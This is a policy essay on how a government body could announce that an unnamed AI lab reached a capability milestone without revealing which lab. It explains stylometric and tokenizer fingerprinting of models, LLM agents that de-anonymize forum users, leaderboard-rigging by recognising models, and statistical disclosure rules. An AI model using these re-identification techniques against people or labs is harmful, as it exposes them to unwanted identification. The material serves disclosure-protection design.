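Labs are easier to protect than Netflix subscribers in one respect, because a notice can be one sentence long, while the average Netflix record contained about 209 ratings, any of which an attacker might know. The drafter can check which candidate labs each detail in that sentence fits.

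The notice can't name a test that only one lab uses, because the name would identify the lab much as an obscure film helped identify a subscriber in the Netflix attack. Rounding numbers helps little. The Netflix attack worked even when some dates and ratings were wrong, and "about four trillion parameters" identifies a lab as well as the exact figure does if only one lab has a model near that size.

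### Why a notice can't include the model's own words

A sample of the model's work would be the most persuasive evidence a publishing body could show the public, but it would also carry the style of the company that trained the model.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on answers that were not in the training data. It identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

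Editing the text removed less of this signal than one might expect:

| What the classifier worked from | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original answers | about 97% |
| Answers with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1% |

The shuffled-word result shows that much of the signal lies in word choice. The paraphrase and translation results show that some of it also lies in what a model writes about, and copy-editing can't remove that part.

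These were good conditions for the classifier, because it had thousands of examples from every candidate. A model that has just reached a milestone is usually unreleased, so outsiders would have no examples of its writing. Sun and colleagues tested a similar case by training the classifier without one model's answers and then using it to classify them. It attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT and tended to make the same mistake with Claude and Gemini. A sample of the model's writing in a notice could therefore direct suspicion at OpenAI regardless of which lab had reported the milestone.

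Training the classifier on older models from the same lab might correct that error. Sun and colleagues found four sizes of the Chinese model Qwen much harder to tell apart than four models from different companies, which suggests that a lab's models resemble one another. They did not test whether a classifier trained on one generation can recognize the next.

An attacker who can choose the question needs much simpler tools. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers, vote for the better one and then learn which models wrote them. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone trying to rig the rankings could recognize a particular model before voting. They collected 50 answers to each test prompt from each of 22 models on the leaderboard. For most models, a basic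 statistical classifier that only counted words could tell that model's answers from the others with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Math problems and prompts in languages other than English worked best. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90 percent of the time, although Chatbot Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model gives its name.

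Reporters can't query the unnamed model behind a government notice, but if the notice printed a test question and the model's answer, they could put the same question to every lab's public models and compare the answers. The publishing body should leave out sample outputs, including paraphrased ones, and the questions that produced them. If the public needs proof that the model can do what the notice claims, someone the public trusts should examine the outputs privately and confirm the claim.

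### What gave away models released under code names

AI companies sometimes test new models under code names on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one interface. Outsiders then try to guess which company made each model. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first appeared as Quasar Alpha and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as Sherlock Alpha. Chinese companies used the method repeatedly in 2026, and 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026) describes the guessing as part of the marketing. The companies wanted to stay anonymous for only a week or so, but identifying them during that time was a real challenge for outsiders.

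Pony Alpha appeared on February 6. Two days later, the blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) described a way to trace it through its tokenizer, which cuts text into the short pieces a model reads. Companies tend to design their own tokenizers and keep them for years. OpenRouter reports how many pieces each prompt contains, so an outsider can send unusual text and compare the counts with those of known models. This identifies the model's family but not its exact version, and the family is enough to name the company. Other people noticed that the model sometimes called itself GLM, the name of a series made by the Chinese company Zhipu, and that Zhipu had announced a release for around that time. Some also connected the name "Pony" to the Year of the Horse, which was about to begin. Five days after the launch, Zhipu confirmed that the model was its own.

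Tracing Ox Alpha took even less time. It appeared on August 20, and the next day a researcher, Ben Davis, was "99% certain" that it was Zhipu's. 李 reports in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* that Davis had compared token counts on 25 prompts and found that Ox Alpha's always differed from those of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 by exactly 75. The model also processed four test videos the way an earlier Zhipu model did. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* describes a second analysis by the research firm CTGT, which got 11 matches out of 11 on its own token tests and recognized one of Zhipu's error messages. Ox Alpha's hidden instruction not to reveal where it came from was useless against this kind of evidence. Zhipu confirmed the identification on August 26.

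Both identifications depended on access to the model, which a notice doesn't give. Hunter Alpha, which appeared on March 11, is the case most like a government notice, because much of the guessing about who made it relied on its published description. According to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed to be from Xiaomi*, a Reuters report, people thought it was DeepSeek's because its profile listed a trillion parameters and room for a million tokens of text, which matched press reports about DeepSeek's next model, and because it gave the same training-data cutoff as DeepSeek's chatbot. A week later Xiaomi, a maker of phones and electric cars, said the model was its own.

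So product details can do harm even when they point to the wrong company. The mistake about Hunter Alpha was harmless, but a similar mistake about a dangerous capability would not be. The notice should leave out the model's size, how much text it can take in, which media it accepts, its price and its release plans. The publishing body should also use a number in place of any project name from the lab's report.

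### Why the lab shouldn't write any of the text

Recent work with AI agents shows that a reader could recover a lot of identifying information from a lab's own report, even after an official has removed the names. A publishing body may want to reuse that report anyway, because the lab knows most about what happened and a government lawyer will worry about misdescribing it.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a language model summarize what each user had posted and strip out names, links and other direct identifiers. Then they gave each summary to an AI agent with web search and asked it who the person was. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67 percent. It gave 25 wrong answers and declined to answer for the rest, so about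 nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying hard to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles are much easier to identify than most. They also tried a harder case, using interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had partly redacted before release to protect the scientists. The agent apparently identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and gave two wrong answers. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so the true number is uncertain. These agents ran on models from around the beginning of 2026, and today's models are considerably stronger.

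Re-identifying a person is hard mainly because there are thousands of candidates. In a test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues used a search to cut 10,000 candidates to 15, and a language model then chose well among them. An attacker trying to name a lab can skip the search because there are only four or five candidates. Each lab has also published a great deal of text for comparison, including research papers, safety plans and announcements.

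Longer texts are also riskier. Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's comments across different film forums. They succeeded for 3 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A two-page summary of a lab's report would give an agent far more details to match than a two-sentence notice.

An official should therefore write the notice from a template, without consulting the lab's report as they write. Paraphrasing the report would not be enough, because the lab's staff may well have drafted it with their own model, and the results for paraphrased answers suggest that a good part of the model's style would remain.

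The same risk returns if the lab reviews the draft. A lab has good reason to want to check it for errors, but its corrections will bring in its own vocabulary. The publishing body can avoid this by sending the blank template to every lab and settling the wording before any of them has something to report.

### How a lab's own safety plan can identify it

Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal has a flaw that careful editing can't fix, because it measures each lab against its own published safety plan.

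An official can replace a phrase that only one lab's plan uses, but the idea behind it may be just as distinctive. In an invented example, three labs' plans set different thresholds for automated research. The first lab's threshold is a model that doubles its pace of progress, the second's is a model that can do a month of an engineer's work unaided, and the third's is a model that runs most of its experiments. A notice that AI has "made research at one company twice as fast" uses none of the first lab's words, but it still matches only that lab's threshold.

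The existence of a notice can also identify the lab, if only one lab's plan sets a threshold low enough for today's models to reach. And when a notice reports a first crossing, readers can eliminate any lab that had already announced crossing its threshold from a short list of candidates.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already describe the automation of research in different ways. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, collect several public statements on the subject:

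| Company | What it has said publicly | Wording in a notice that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman expects an automated AI researcher by 2028 | "an automated AI researcher, ahead of schedule" |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away; half of new code at Google is AI-generated | "AI writes half of the company's new code" |
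| Anthropic | Dario Amodei says some of the strongest engineers he has met hand over almost all their coding to AI | "engineers have handed nearly all coding to AI" |

Readers will remember these remarks and company statistics better than anything in a safety plan, but the wording of formal thresholds can be equally revealing. Many readers of METR's review would associate the words "early warning threshold" with Anthropic.

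Before it settles on any wording, the publishing body should put the current versions of all the plans side by side and compare five things:

- whether each plan has a threshold for automated research at all
- whether the threshold concerns what a model can do in a test or what it has done to the lab's pace of work
- what the plan compares the model with, such as a junior employee or the lab's progress in an earlier year
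- who decides that the lab has crossed it, and on what evidence
- whether the lab has already said publicly that it has crossed it or ruled it out

A difference on any of these points can rule out a lab. Labs also change their plans, so wording that fitted three labs in the spring may fit only one by the fall.

### What a common threshold would need

The remedy is a single threshold that applies to every lab. The trigger in the original proposal has the advantage that no agency has to define anything. With a common threshold, the publishing body would have to write a definition and publish it before any lab was known to have met it. If the definition came out afterwards, readers would suspect that officials had fitted it to the lab that reported.

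A possible starting point is the AI Incident Reporting Act, already drafted in Congress. It would cover models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, which is wording that isn't specific to any lab. But the phrase is too loose to serve as a threshold. One company might decide it had passed "materially accelerate" a year ago while another with the same tools decided it hadn't, so the notice would again depend on a particular lab's habits.

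A usable definition has to name something measurable. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has had. Some of these measures would suit an anonymous notice much better than others, though Chan and colleagues don't discuss such notices.

Tests of models on research tasks are the best candidate, since an agency can give every lab the same tasks under the same conditions. But existing tests mostly cover software engineering and barely measure how well models choose which ideas to pursue. High scores also don't translate directly into faster research. Staff surveys come closer to measuring real effects, but their results depend on the questions and on who answers, so every lab would have to use the same survey.

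Headcounts and the division of computing power between projects are poor triggers for an anonymous notice. Chan and colleagues recommend them as measures that independent researchers can start to estimate from public sources, but if outsiders can estimate how close each lab is to the threshold, they can work out which one crossed it.

Chan and colleagues also stress that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and that several work better together. The notice can still be short, because the agency could require passing results on several measures, examine the figures privately and publish only the overall result. Chan and colleagues want governments to build systems for confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals.

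Every lab that readers might plausibly suspect would have to take the common test. If Google declined, readers choosing among three labs could rule it out and would have only two left. Unlike a law, a voluntary agreement with CAISI would let a company that wanted to embarrass its competitors pull out and make them easier to identify.

Even a neutral definition can point to one lab. If a lab has published a score just below the threshold, readers will assume that it was the next to reach it. The publishing body can reduce this risk by keeping its test tasks secret and asking labs not to publish their scores on the common test, but it can't stop them from publishing results on similar tests.

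### One notice in three drafts

The four invented labs from the earlier example show how these rules work together. Readers start by giving lab A a 45 percent chance of being the one that reached the milestone, B 30 percent, C 20 percent and D 5 percent. This time lab B has reported the milestone. Readers can find out that only B's safety plan uses the term "Research Autonomy Level 3", and that A and B normally have outside testers examine their models while C and D test their own.

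An official who wants to be as informative as possible might write this:

> A U.S. lab has an unreleased model of about four trillion parameters that has reached Research Autonomy Level 3. It completed 41 of the 50 projects in the lab's internal research test, and outside testers have confirmed the result.

This draft fits only lab B. A reader can find the term in B's plan with one search, and the model's size and the internal test would further confirm the match if anyone leaked them.

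A more careful official takes out the term, the size and the score:

> A U.S. lab has an unreleased model that can complete most AI research projects that would take a skilled person a week. Outside testers have confirmed the result.

The public loses the score and any way to compare the result with a published plan, but it still learns roughly how capable the model is. The draft is less anonymous than it looks, because its second sentence fits A and B much better than C and D. If readers think that sentence is nine times as likely to appear when the source is A or B as when it is C or D, the probabilities become 58 percent for A, 39 percent for B and about 4 percent for C and D together. A's probability exceeds the 50 percent limit, and most people would blame A even though it reported nothing. Because A knows it reported nothing, it would be 92 percent sure that the source was B.

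The third draft moves the detail out of the notice:

> At least one U.S. lab has a model that meets the government's published definition of automated AI research.

| Draft | Labs it still fits | Highest probability | Effective number of candidates | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | B | 100% (B) | 1.0 | nothing |
| Intermediate | A and B, with C and D unlikely | 58% (A) | 2.3 | the score, the model's size and the link to a safety plan |
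| General | A, B, C and D | 45% (A) | 3.3 | also whether the model is released and, unless the definition covers them, the length of the projects and the outside check |

The general draft does not change the odds of which lab reached the milestone. It barely meets the 50 percent limit, and the publication date can still push lab A's probability above that limit. Lab A would still see a 55 percent chance that the milestone was lab B's, and no wording can lower that.

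The words "U.S. lab" stay in the notice because they reveal almost nothing about which lab it is when all the serious candidates are American, and it would be useful for the public to know that the model is in the United States.

On its own, the general draft is rather uninformative because it doesn't define "automated AI research." The published definition can specify projects that take a skilled person a week, a success rate of 80 percent and a check by government testers. Those facts would be true of any lab that triggered the notice, so they would give readers no reason to suspect one lab over another. The public would learn most of what the intermediate draft contained, but not how far the model exceeded the threshold or whether customers were already using it.

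## Applying statistical agencies' rules for small groups of firms

"At least one U.S. lab" is a count, and government statisticians have rules for when a count or total reveals too much about a company. Their situation resembles the publishing body's because they collect figures from companies under a promise of confidentiality, many industries have only a few large producers, and those producers' competitors are the readers best able to misuse a figure.

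SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter in a handbook for European statistical offices, describes the simplest case, in which a region has only one mining company. A table of mining turnover by region then shows that company's turnover to anyone who knows the industry. The company may refuse to answer the next survey, or answer falsely if the survey is compulsory. A lab that felt exposed by a notice could likewise make its next report late or vague.

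### How agencies decide that a figure is unsafe

Most agencies start with a minimum number of respondents, usually three. If a total covers two companies, either one can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With three, no company can do this alone. Some U.S. agencies require five, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), which was for years the U.S. government's guide to these methods.

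A higher minimum number of companies per total protects against companies that pool their figures. If two of them might do so, the minimum has to be four. SDCTools advises against going much further, because an agency rarely knows how many companies might pool their figures. In its example, 99 of the 100 companies in a total are publicly traded and publish their own figures, so anyone can work out the figure for the hundredth. An agency that guarded against this everywhere would have to hide every total with fewer than 101 companies.

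Requiring a minimum number of companies gives little protection when one is much larger than the rest. Many agencies therefore add a dominance rule, which treats a total as unsafe to publish if the largest one or two contributors account for more than a set share of it. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Agency Practices* (1994) quotes the rule used by the Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. The rule required at least three observations, and each respondent had to make up less than 60 percent of the total unless it gave written permission.

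A dominance rule based only on the largest company's share doesn't account for what the second-largest company knows. SDCTools gives the example of a total of 100,000 in which the largest company reported 50,000 and the second-largest 49,000. The total passes a 90 percent rule, but the second-largest company can subtract its own figure and conclude that the largest reported at most 51,000, which is only 2 percent above the true figure.

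Both guides prefer the p-percent rule, which takes this subtraction into account. A total is unsafe if:

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

T is the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second-largest. If the second-largest company subtracts x₂ from T, it gets x₁ plus the sum of the smaller companies' contributions. That sum is the error in its estimate of x₁, and the total is unsafe if the error is less than p percent of x₁.

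A publishing body could need this rule if it published industry-wide totals, as Chan and colleagues suggest. In a hypothetical example, labs K, L and M report 100, 60 and 10 units of research compute, and the body wants to publish the total of 170.

| Who estimates lab K's figure | What they subtract from 170 | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | nothing | 170 | 70% |
| Lab M | 10 | 160 | 60% |
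| Lab L | 60 | 110 | 10% |
| Labs L and M together | 70 | 100 | none |

The total has three contributors, and K's share is 59 percent, so the total would just have passed the Economic Research Service's rule. It fails a 15 percent rule, because lab M's 10 units are less than 15 percent of K's 100. Lab L would know the research compute of K, its main competitor, to within a tenth. An investor who had seen L's and M's figures would know K's exactly.

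The committee's derivation of the 15 percent rule assumes that, before publication, a company can estimate a competitor's figure only to within 100 percent, or between zero and twice the true value. Outsiders' estimates of AI labs' compute are probably more accurate than that. A stricter version, the pq rule, assumes that companies can already estimate each other's figures to within q percent, and divides p by q to find how large the smaller contributions combined must be relative to the largest. If labs could estimate each other's compute to within 50 percent, the smaller labs would have to report at least 30 units between them, instead of 15, for the total to be safe.

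When a total fails the test, agencies sometimes ask a company for a waiver, which is written permission to publish despite the risk. If lab K agreed, the rule would only have to protect L and M. K could subtract its own 100 from the total and estimate L's figure at 70. That estimate is 17 percent too high, which is enough for the total to pass. Agencies also have to treat companies with the same owner as a single contributor, so two Google subsidiaries on a register of developers would count as one lab.

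Both guides tell agencies to keep the value of p secret. The committee gives an example in which readers use other totals to work out that a hidden figure is between 80 and 120. If they also know that the agency protects hidden figures by exactly 20 percent either way, they can conclude that the true value is 100. This secrecy would be awkward for a publishing body that wants to announce its rules in advance, but the body would need it only for amounts such as compute. In a count, every lab contributes one, so the p-percent rule requires at least three labs whatever p is.

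### Why hiding one number means hiding others

Leaving an unsafe figure out of a published table is called primary suppression. Statisticians also leave out safe figures that readers could use to calculate the unsafe one, which is called complementary suppression.

Suppose a publishing body covers five labs and wants to report how many of them passed a cyber milestone and a biology milestone for the first time in each of two quarters:

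| | First quarter | Second quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Biology | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 9 |

With a minimum of three, both first-quarter counts are too small to publish. If the body hides only the cyber count, a reader can recover it by subtracting the second-quarter count of 3 from the row total of 4. Hiding both first-quarter counts doesn't help, because each is the only hidden count in its row and can be recovered the same way. The body has to hide the two second-quarter counts too, although each meets the minimum. In any two-by-two table with published totals, protecting one count requires hiding all four.

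The totals still limit what the hidden counts can be. The cyber count for the first quarter can't be more than 3, because labs passed only three milestones in that quarter, and it could be as low as 0. Once a reader picks a value for it, the other three counts follow, so there are only four possibilities:

| Cyber, first quarter | Cyber, second quarter | Biology, first quarter | Biology, second quarter |
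|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 (true) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

A lab can narrow these down further. If it passed the cyber milestone in the first quarter, it knows the count was at least 1 and can cross out the top row. If it passed the biology milestone in the same quarter, it can cross out the bottom row as well.

The first-quarter total of 3 may not be safe either. If the lab that passed the cyber milestone was also one of the two that passed the biology milestone, the three passes came from only two labs. The publishing body therefore has to apply the minimum to the number of different labs, not the number of passes. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology similarly warns about hidden cells that look safe when combined but contain the same few respondents.

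### How agencies and researchers recover hidden figures

Larger tables have too many possibilities to list by hand, so agencies check them with linear programming, a method for finding the highest or lowest value of a quantity that obeys a set of linear equations and limits. The audit has three steps:

1. Write every published row and column total as an equation, with the hidden figures as unknowns that can't be negative.
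2. Find the highest and lowest value that each hidden figure could take.
3. Compare that range with the true value. If the two ends are equal, any reader can calculate the figure exactly. If they are too close to the truth, the agency has to hide more cells and run the audit again.

For the first cyber count in the labs' table, the audit would return 0 and 3. The U.S. Census Bureau and Statistics Canada have had software for such audits since the mid-1970s.

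Someone checking a table by eye can easily miss a way to work out a hidden count. The committee prints a fictitious table of delinquent children in four counties, divided by the education of the head of the household. Nine of the 16 counts are hidden, with at least two hidden in every row and column that has any. But a reader who adds two of the rows and subtracts two of the columns cancels out every hidden count except one, which is 1. The committee's safe version hides a different set of nine counts.

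The standard audit is based only on what the public knows. If a table row has two hidden figures, each from a single company, each company can subtract its own figure to learn the other's, even if the public can only estimate the figures within a wide range. Agencies have to check for such cases separately.

Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020) did the same calculation on real business data in *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns*. They used tables of employment by county and industry, in which the Census Bureau had replaced more than half of the county-industry figures with ranges to protect individual firms. County figures have to add up to state figures, state figures to national ones, and detailed industries to broader ones. Eckert and colleagues combined these constraints with the ranges in a linear program with millions of unknowns, which a computing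 cluster at Yale could solve for every year from 1975 to 2016 in a day.

One of their examples is Autauga County in Alabama. In 2010 the published tables showed 33 people working in agriculture and forestry, 27 of them in the forestry and logging branch. The Census Bureau gave only a range, 0 to 19, for the county's one other branch, support services. Subtracting 27 from 33 puts that branch at about 6 people. The bureau had also altered the published figures by up to 2 percent, so the true number could be from 4.7 to 7.3, which means 5, 6 or 7 people.

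Most of the reconstructed figures are less certain than that. When the equations left several possibilities, the program chose numbers close to the middle of the official ranges, and Eckert and colleagues caution that the results may not be the true values and do not show which firms are involved. But a reader trying to learn about one lab has far fewer unknowns and usually already knows the labs' names.

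The Autauga calculation worked because the agency published related figures at several levels. Reports about AI labs could overlap in the same way. If Commerce announced that three U.S. developers had passed a milestone and a California agency announced that two developers in the state had, readers would know that the third was based in another state, which would leave few candidates. Agencies would have to agree on what to withhold before any of them published.

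### What agencies publish about industries with few producers

U.S. uranium production is about as concentrated as frontier AI. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports output from mills and from in-situ leach plants, which dissolve uranium underground and pump it to the surface.

| Thousand pounds of uranium concentrate | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills | withheld | withheld | 0 | withheld |
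| In-situ-leach plants | withheld | withheld | 50 | withheld |
| U.S. total | 1,447 | withheld | 50 | 657 |

In 2018 the United States had one working mill, White Mesa in Utah, and six leaching operations, according to World Nuclear News' *New US uranium production and resource data released* (2019). A figure for mills would therefore have revealed White Mesa's output. EIA presumably withheld the leaching figure as well so that readers couldn't subtract it from the total to get the same number. In 2020 EIA also withheld the total.

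Utilities asked EIA for a finer breakdown of uranium stocks. EIA's *Disclosure Analysis Review Report* (2025) tested splitting the 43 respondents into eight groups and showing four types of material for each. Under its p-percent rule and its minimum of three responses, EIA would have had to withhold many more cells. It recommended six groups of seven or eight respondents, and warned that it might still have to withhold some national figures it had been publishing. A body publishing data on five labs couldn't split them at all under the same three-response minimum, because one of the groups would have fewer than three members.

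When there is only one producer, an agency can't hide its output by combining it with that of others. Jaskula (2026) reports in *Lithium*, a U.S. Geological Survey summary, that one brine operation in Nevada accounted for all commercial-scale U.S. lithium production, but withholds the amount. Third Way's *US Import Dependency and China's Share* (2026), a chart based on the same set of summaries, also marks data for cesium, antimony, tungsten and several other minerals as withheld.

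USGS (2026) withheld the amount of lithium produced in the United States but reported that production had increased. Anyone who follows the industry could tell which company had produced more. The agency evidently thought that revealing the direction was harmless as long as the amount stayed secret. A milestone notice has no amount to withhold, because the only sensitive information is that a lab has crossed a threshold.

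The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates U.S. futures markets, hides the number of companies instead of the amounts. Its monthly report on banks, described in the CFTC's *Explanatory Notes*, covers every market in which at least five banks hold reportable positions. It gives the combined positions of U.S. banks and, separately, those of non-U.S. banks. If either group has fewer than four members, the CFTC replaces the number of banks in each group with the overall number.

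Both groups can have four members only if the market has at least eight banks. With five, six or seven, the CFTC always leaves out the split, so readers learn nothing new from the omission. A publishing body should look for rules like this, whose omissions readers can predict without knowing the confidential information. However, if a market has only one non-U.S. bank, the CFTC still publishes that bank's full position as the non-U.S. total, and a competitor may be able to guess whose it is.

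### The five-company rule in antitrust policy

U.S. antitrust officials used to have a stricter standard for companies that share information with each other. Competitors can use a survey of prices or wages to collude, so the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set out conditions under which a survey would normally be safe from prosecution. They wrote these for health care in the 1990s and later applied them to other industries. WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) and American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* list the conditions:

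- A third party ran the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five companies contributed to each statistic.
- No company made up more than 25 percent of a statistic.
- Recipients could not work out which company had supplied a particular figure.

The Justice Department withdrew this safe harbor on February 3, 2023. Doha Mekki, a senior antitrust official, had explained why in a speech the day before, which McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges* summarizes. She said that an exchange with five participants can still do harm, especially if together they have a large share of the market, that algorithms and AI have made data more than three months old more valuable to competitors, and that a third party managing the exchange can make the harm worse. The department now judges each exchange on general antitrust principles, according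 to the National Law Review's *Justice Department Changes Antitrust Policies for Evaluating Statistical and Other Information Exchange*.

The safe harbor covered exchanges between competitors, so it would not have applied to a government notice. But Mekki's objections apply closely to frontier labs. Five labs would make up nearly the whole frontier, and their researchers have better tools than anyone for extracting information from old data. Labs K, L and M would have failed the old safe harbor test anyway, because there are only three contributors and K accounts for 59 percent of the total.

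A count showing that all five labs had passed a milestone would have met both numerical conditions, because it had five contributors and each made up 20 percent of the total, but it would still have revealed every lab's result.

### What a count of labs reveals

If a published count must cover at least three labs, the publishing body would have to withhold the statement "one lab has reached the milestone". Saying "at least one lab" helps only if readers think the true number might be higher. If they know that the body publishes as soon as it receives a first report, they will read "at least one" as "one".

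Waiting for two more labs to pass would satisfy the minimum but delay publication. It would also change what readers learn about the other labs. Suppose there are five labs and readers think each is equally likely to have passed. The table shows the probability that different readers would assign to any particular lab, other than their own, having passed.

| Labs that have passed, out of five | Outsider | A lab that has passed | A lab that has not passed |
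|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | |

Waiting to publish until several labs have passed helps conceal which lab was first. If only one lab has passed, a leak that lab B passed reveals that B was first, but if three have passed, the same leak leaves a one-in-three chance that it was B. However, each additional pass makes it more likely that any given lab has the capability, so the body protects one lab's lead by exposing the whole group to more suspicion.

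Unequal odds make that exposure worse. Labs A, B, C and D in the earlier example had 45, 30, 20 and 5 percent chances of being first. Suppose that after each pass, the labs still in the race keep the same odds relative to each other. If the publishing body then announces that three of the four have passed, the chance of being among those three is 96 percent for A, 92 percent for B, 85 percent for C and 27 percent for D. The announcement would come close to identifying all three labs even though it meets the minimum of three.

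In the quarterly table, the biology total of five identifies all five labs even if the publishing body hides the four inner counts. This is attribute disclosure, as in the earlier example of a register with only five developers. SDCTools' *Frequency tables* calls it group attribute disclosure and describes it as a neglected threat.

The U.S. Social Security Administration prohibits tables in which one cell equals the total for its row or column. This rule would rule out publishing the biology figure, since the number of labs that have passed equals the total.

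The cyber figure would satisfy that rule, but it has a related problem. Four of the five labs have passed, so the one that hasn't would know that all of its competitors have. SDCTools calls this within-group disclosure. The lagging lab would then know which competitors are worth copying, although readers outside the industry would still be unsure whether any particular lab had passed.

A minimum of three doesn't work for a group of five labs if the publishing body applies it strictly. When the list of labs is public, a count of those that have passed also reveals how many haven't. If three have passed, the two that haven't form a group that is too small. Any other split also leaves one group with fewer than three members, and if all five have passed, the count reveals every lab's result. The body would need at least six labs for even one mixed result to be safe.

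Updates can reveal a lab even if the first announcement is safe. If the count is three in March and four in June, readers know that one lab passed in between, and they can use what they know about that period to work out which. Statisticians call this differencing, and hiding cells within each table doesn't prevent it. In October 2012, for example, the CFTC told readers of its monthly bank report that the gold and silver figures included a newly classified non-U.S. bank. A trader could roughly estimate that bank's position by comparing those figures with September's, though other banks' trades that month also affected the difference.

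Agencies sometimes alter small numbers instead of leaving them out. One method randomly rounds each count to a multiple of five, with the nearer multiple more likely. It would turn a count of 1 into 0 four times out of five and into 5 otherwise. Another method, controlled tabular adjustment, would replace 1 with either 0 or 3. Such changes do little harm in a large table of households, but in a milestone notice the government would be announcing that no lab had passed, or that several had, when the true number was one.

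### Where the comparison breaks down

Statistical agencies often treat the number of companies as public. Until 2017 the Census Bureau published the number of establishments in a county's industry even when it suppressed their employment. It now omits any cell with fewer than three establishments. The agency that runs the Census of Agriculture withholds amounts that come from fewer than three farms but does not consider counts sensitive, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology. Anyone driving past can see that a farm exists, so the farmer wants to hide only how much it sells. A lab wants to hide that it belongs in the count, much as a bank may want to hide that it has borrowed from a central bank. The agencies' long record of publishing counts therefore offers less reassurance about publishing a count of labs.

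A withheld figure can also reveal more about milestones than about uranium. EIA prints a zero when there was no production and a "W" when it withholds a figure, so readers can infer from a "W" that somebody produced uranium. This matters little when everyone knows that the mill was running. But if the publishing body printed a zero for a milestone every quarter and then printed "withheld", the public would know that one or two labs had reached it. To keep that secret, the body would have to print "fewer than three" from the start until a third lab reached the milestone, and the public would be unable to tell in which quarter the first lab did.

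Statistical agencies can accept gaps because most of their data are routine. An analyst who can't find this year's lithium output can use an estimate or wait for next year's figure. When agencies combine small groups, they lose some detail but rarely the main finding. Lawmakers deciding how to respond to automated AI research might not be able to wait until three companies had achieved it, and grouping the first lab with others would make the notice nearly meaningless.

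The p-percent rule and the audit would still be useful for regular reports, such as quarterly totals of research compute, where a late or missing figure does little harm. The FRONTIER Act's annual summary of safety incidents would need similar checks, because "anonymized and aggregated" figures give little protection if two developers account for all the incidents. When the first lab reaches a milestone, a publishing body has to choose between waiting for the three-lab minimum and telling the public promptly. If it publishes promptly, it relies on readers being unsure which lab it was, and it should tell labs beforehand that the notice will not meet statistical agencies' standard for company data.

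## Choosing how long to wait before publishing

A publishing body can leave almost every detail out of a notice, but it can't hide the day the notice comes out. In the example with labs A, B, C and D, the general wording left the odds unchanged, but an unlucky date raised the probability that lab A had reached the milestone from 45 percent to 71 percent. Waiting makes the date less revealing but the news older, and labs now replace their best models every few weeks.

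### How readers match a date to a lab

A lab trains a new model, tests it, shares it with partners and then releases it, and outsiders learn some of those dates at the time and others much later. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30 and released it to the public on October 13. The model scored 166 on Epoch AI's capability index, nine points above the model Google had released in early September. If a milestone notice had been dated September 20, Google would have seemed an unlikely match that day but a likely one a month later. The publishing body therefore has to consider what readers will know in six months as well as what they know on the day of publication.

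Hobbyists already try to identify unnamed models from details such as dates and scores. METR's November report on Anthropic included a chart that showed some models only under labels such as "Model 2". In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of them shared dates with public models and inferred that they were other versions of those models. dprkay also took "Model 4" to be a member of Anthropic's Mythos family, mostly because of its high score and the usual spacing of Anthropic's releases. These are guesses, and the chart covered a single company, but readers could try the same method on a series of dated government notices.

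Company statements can make it much easier to match a milestone to a lab. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on METR's report, that Anthropic had already crossed it. A publishing body can't ask a company to reword a securities filing to fit the body's publication schedule.

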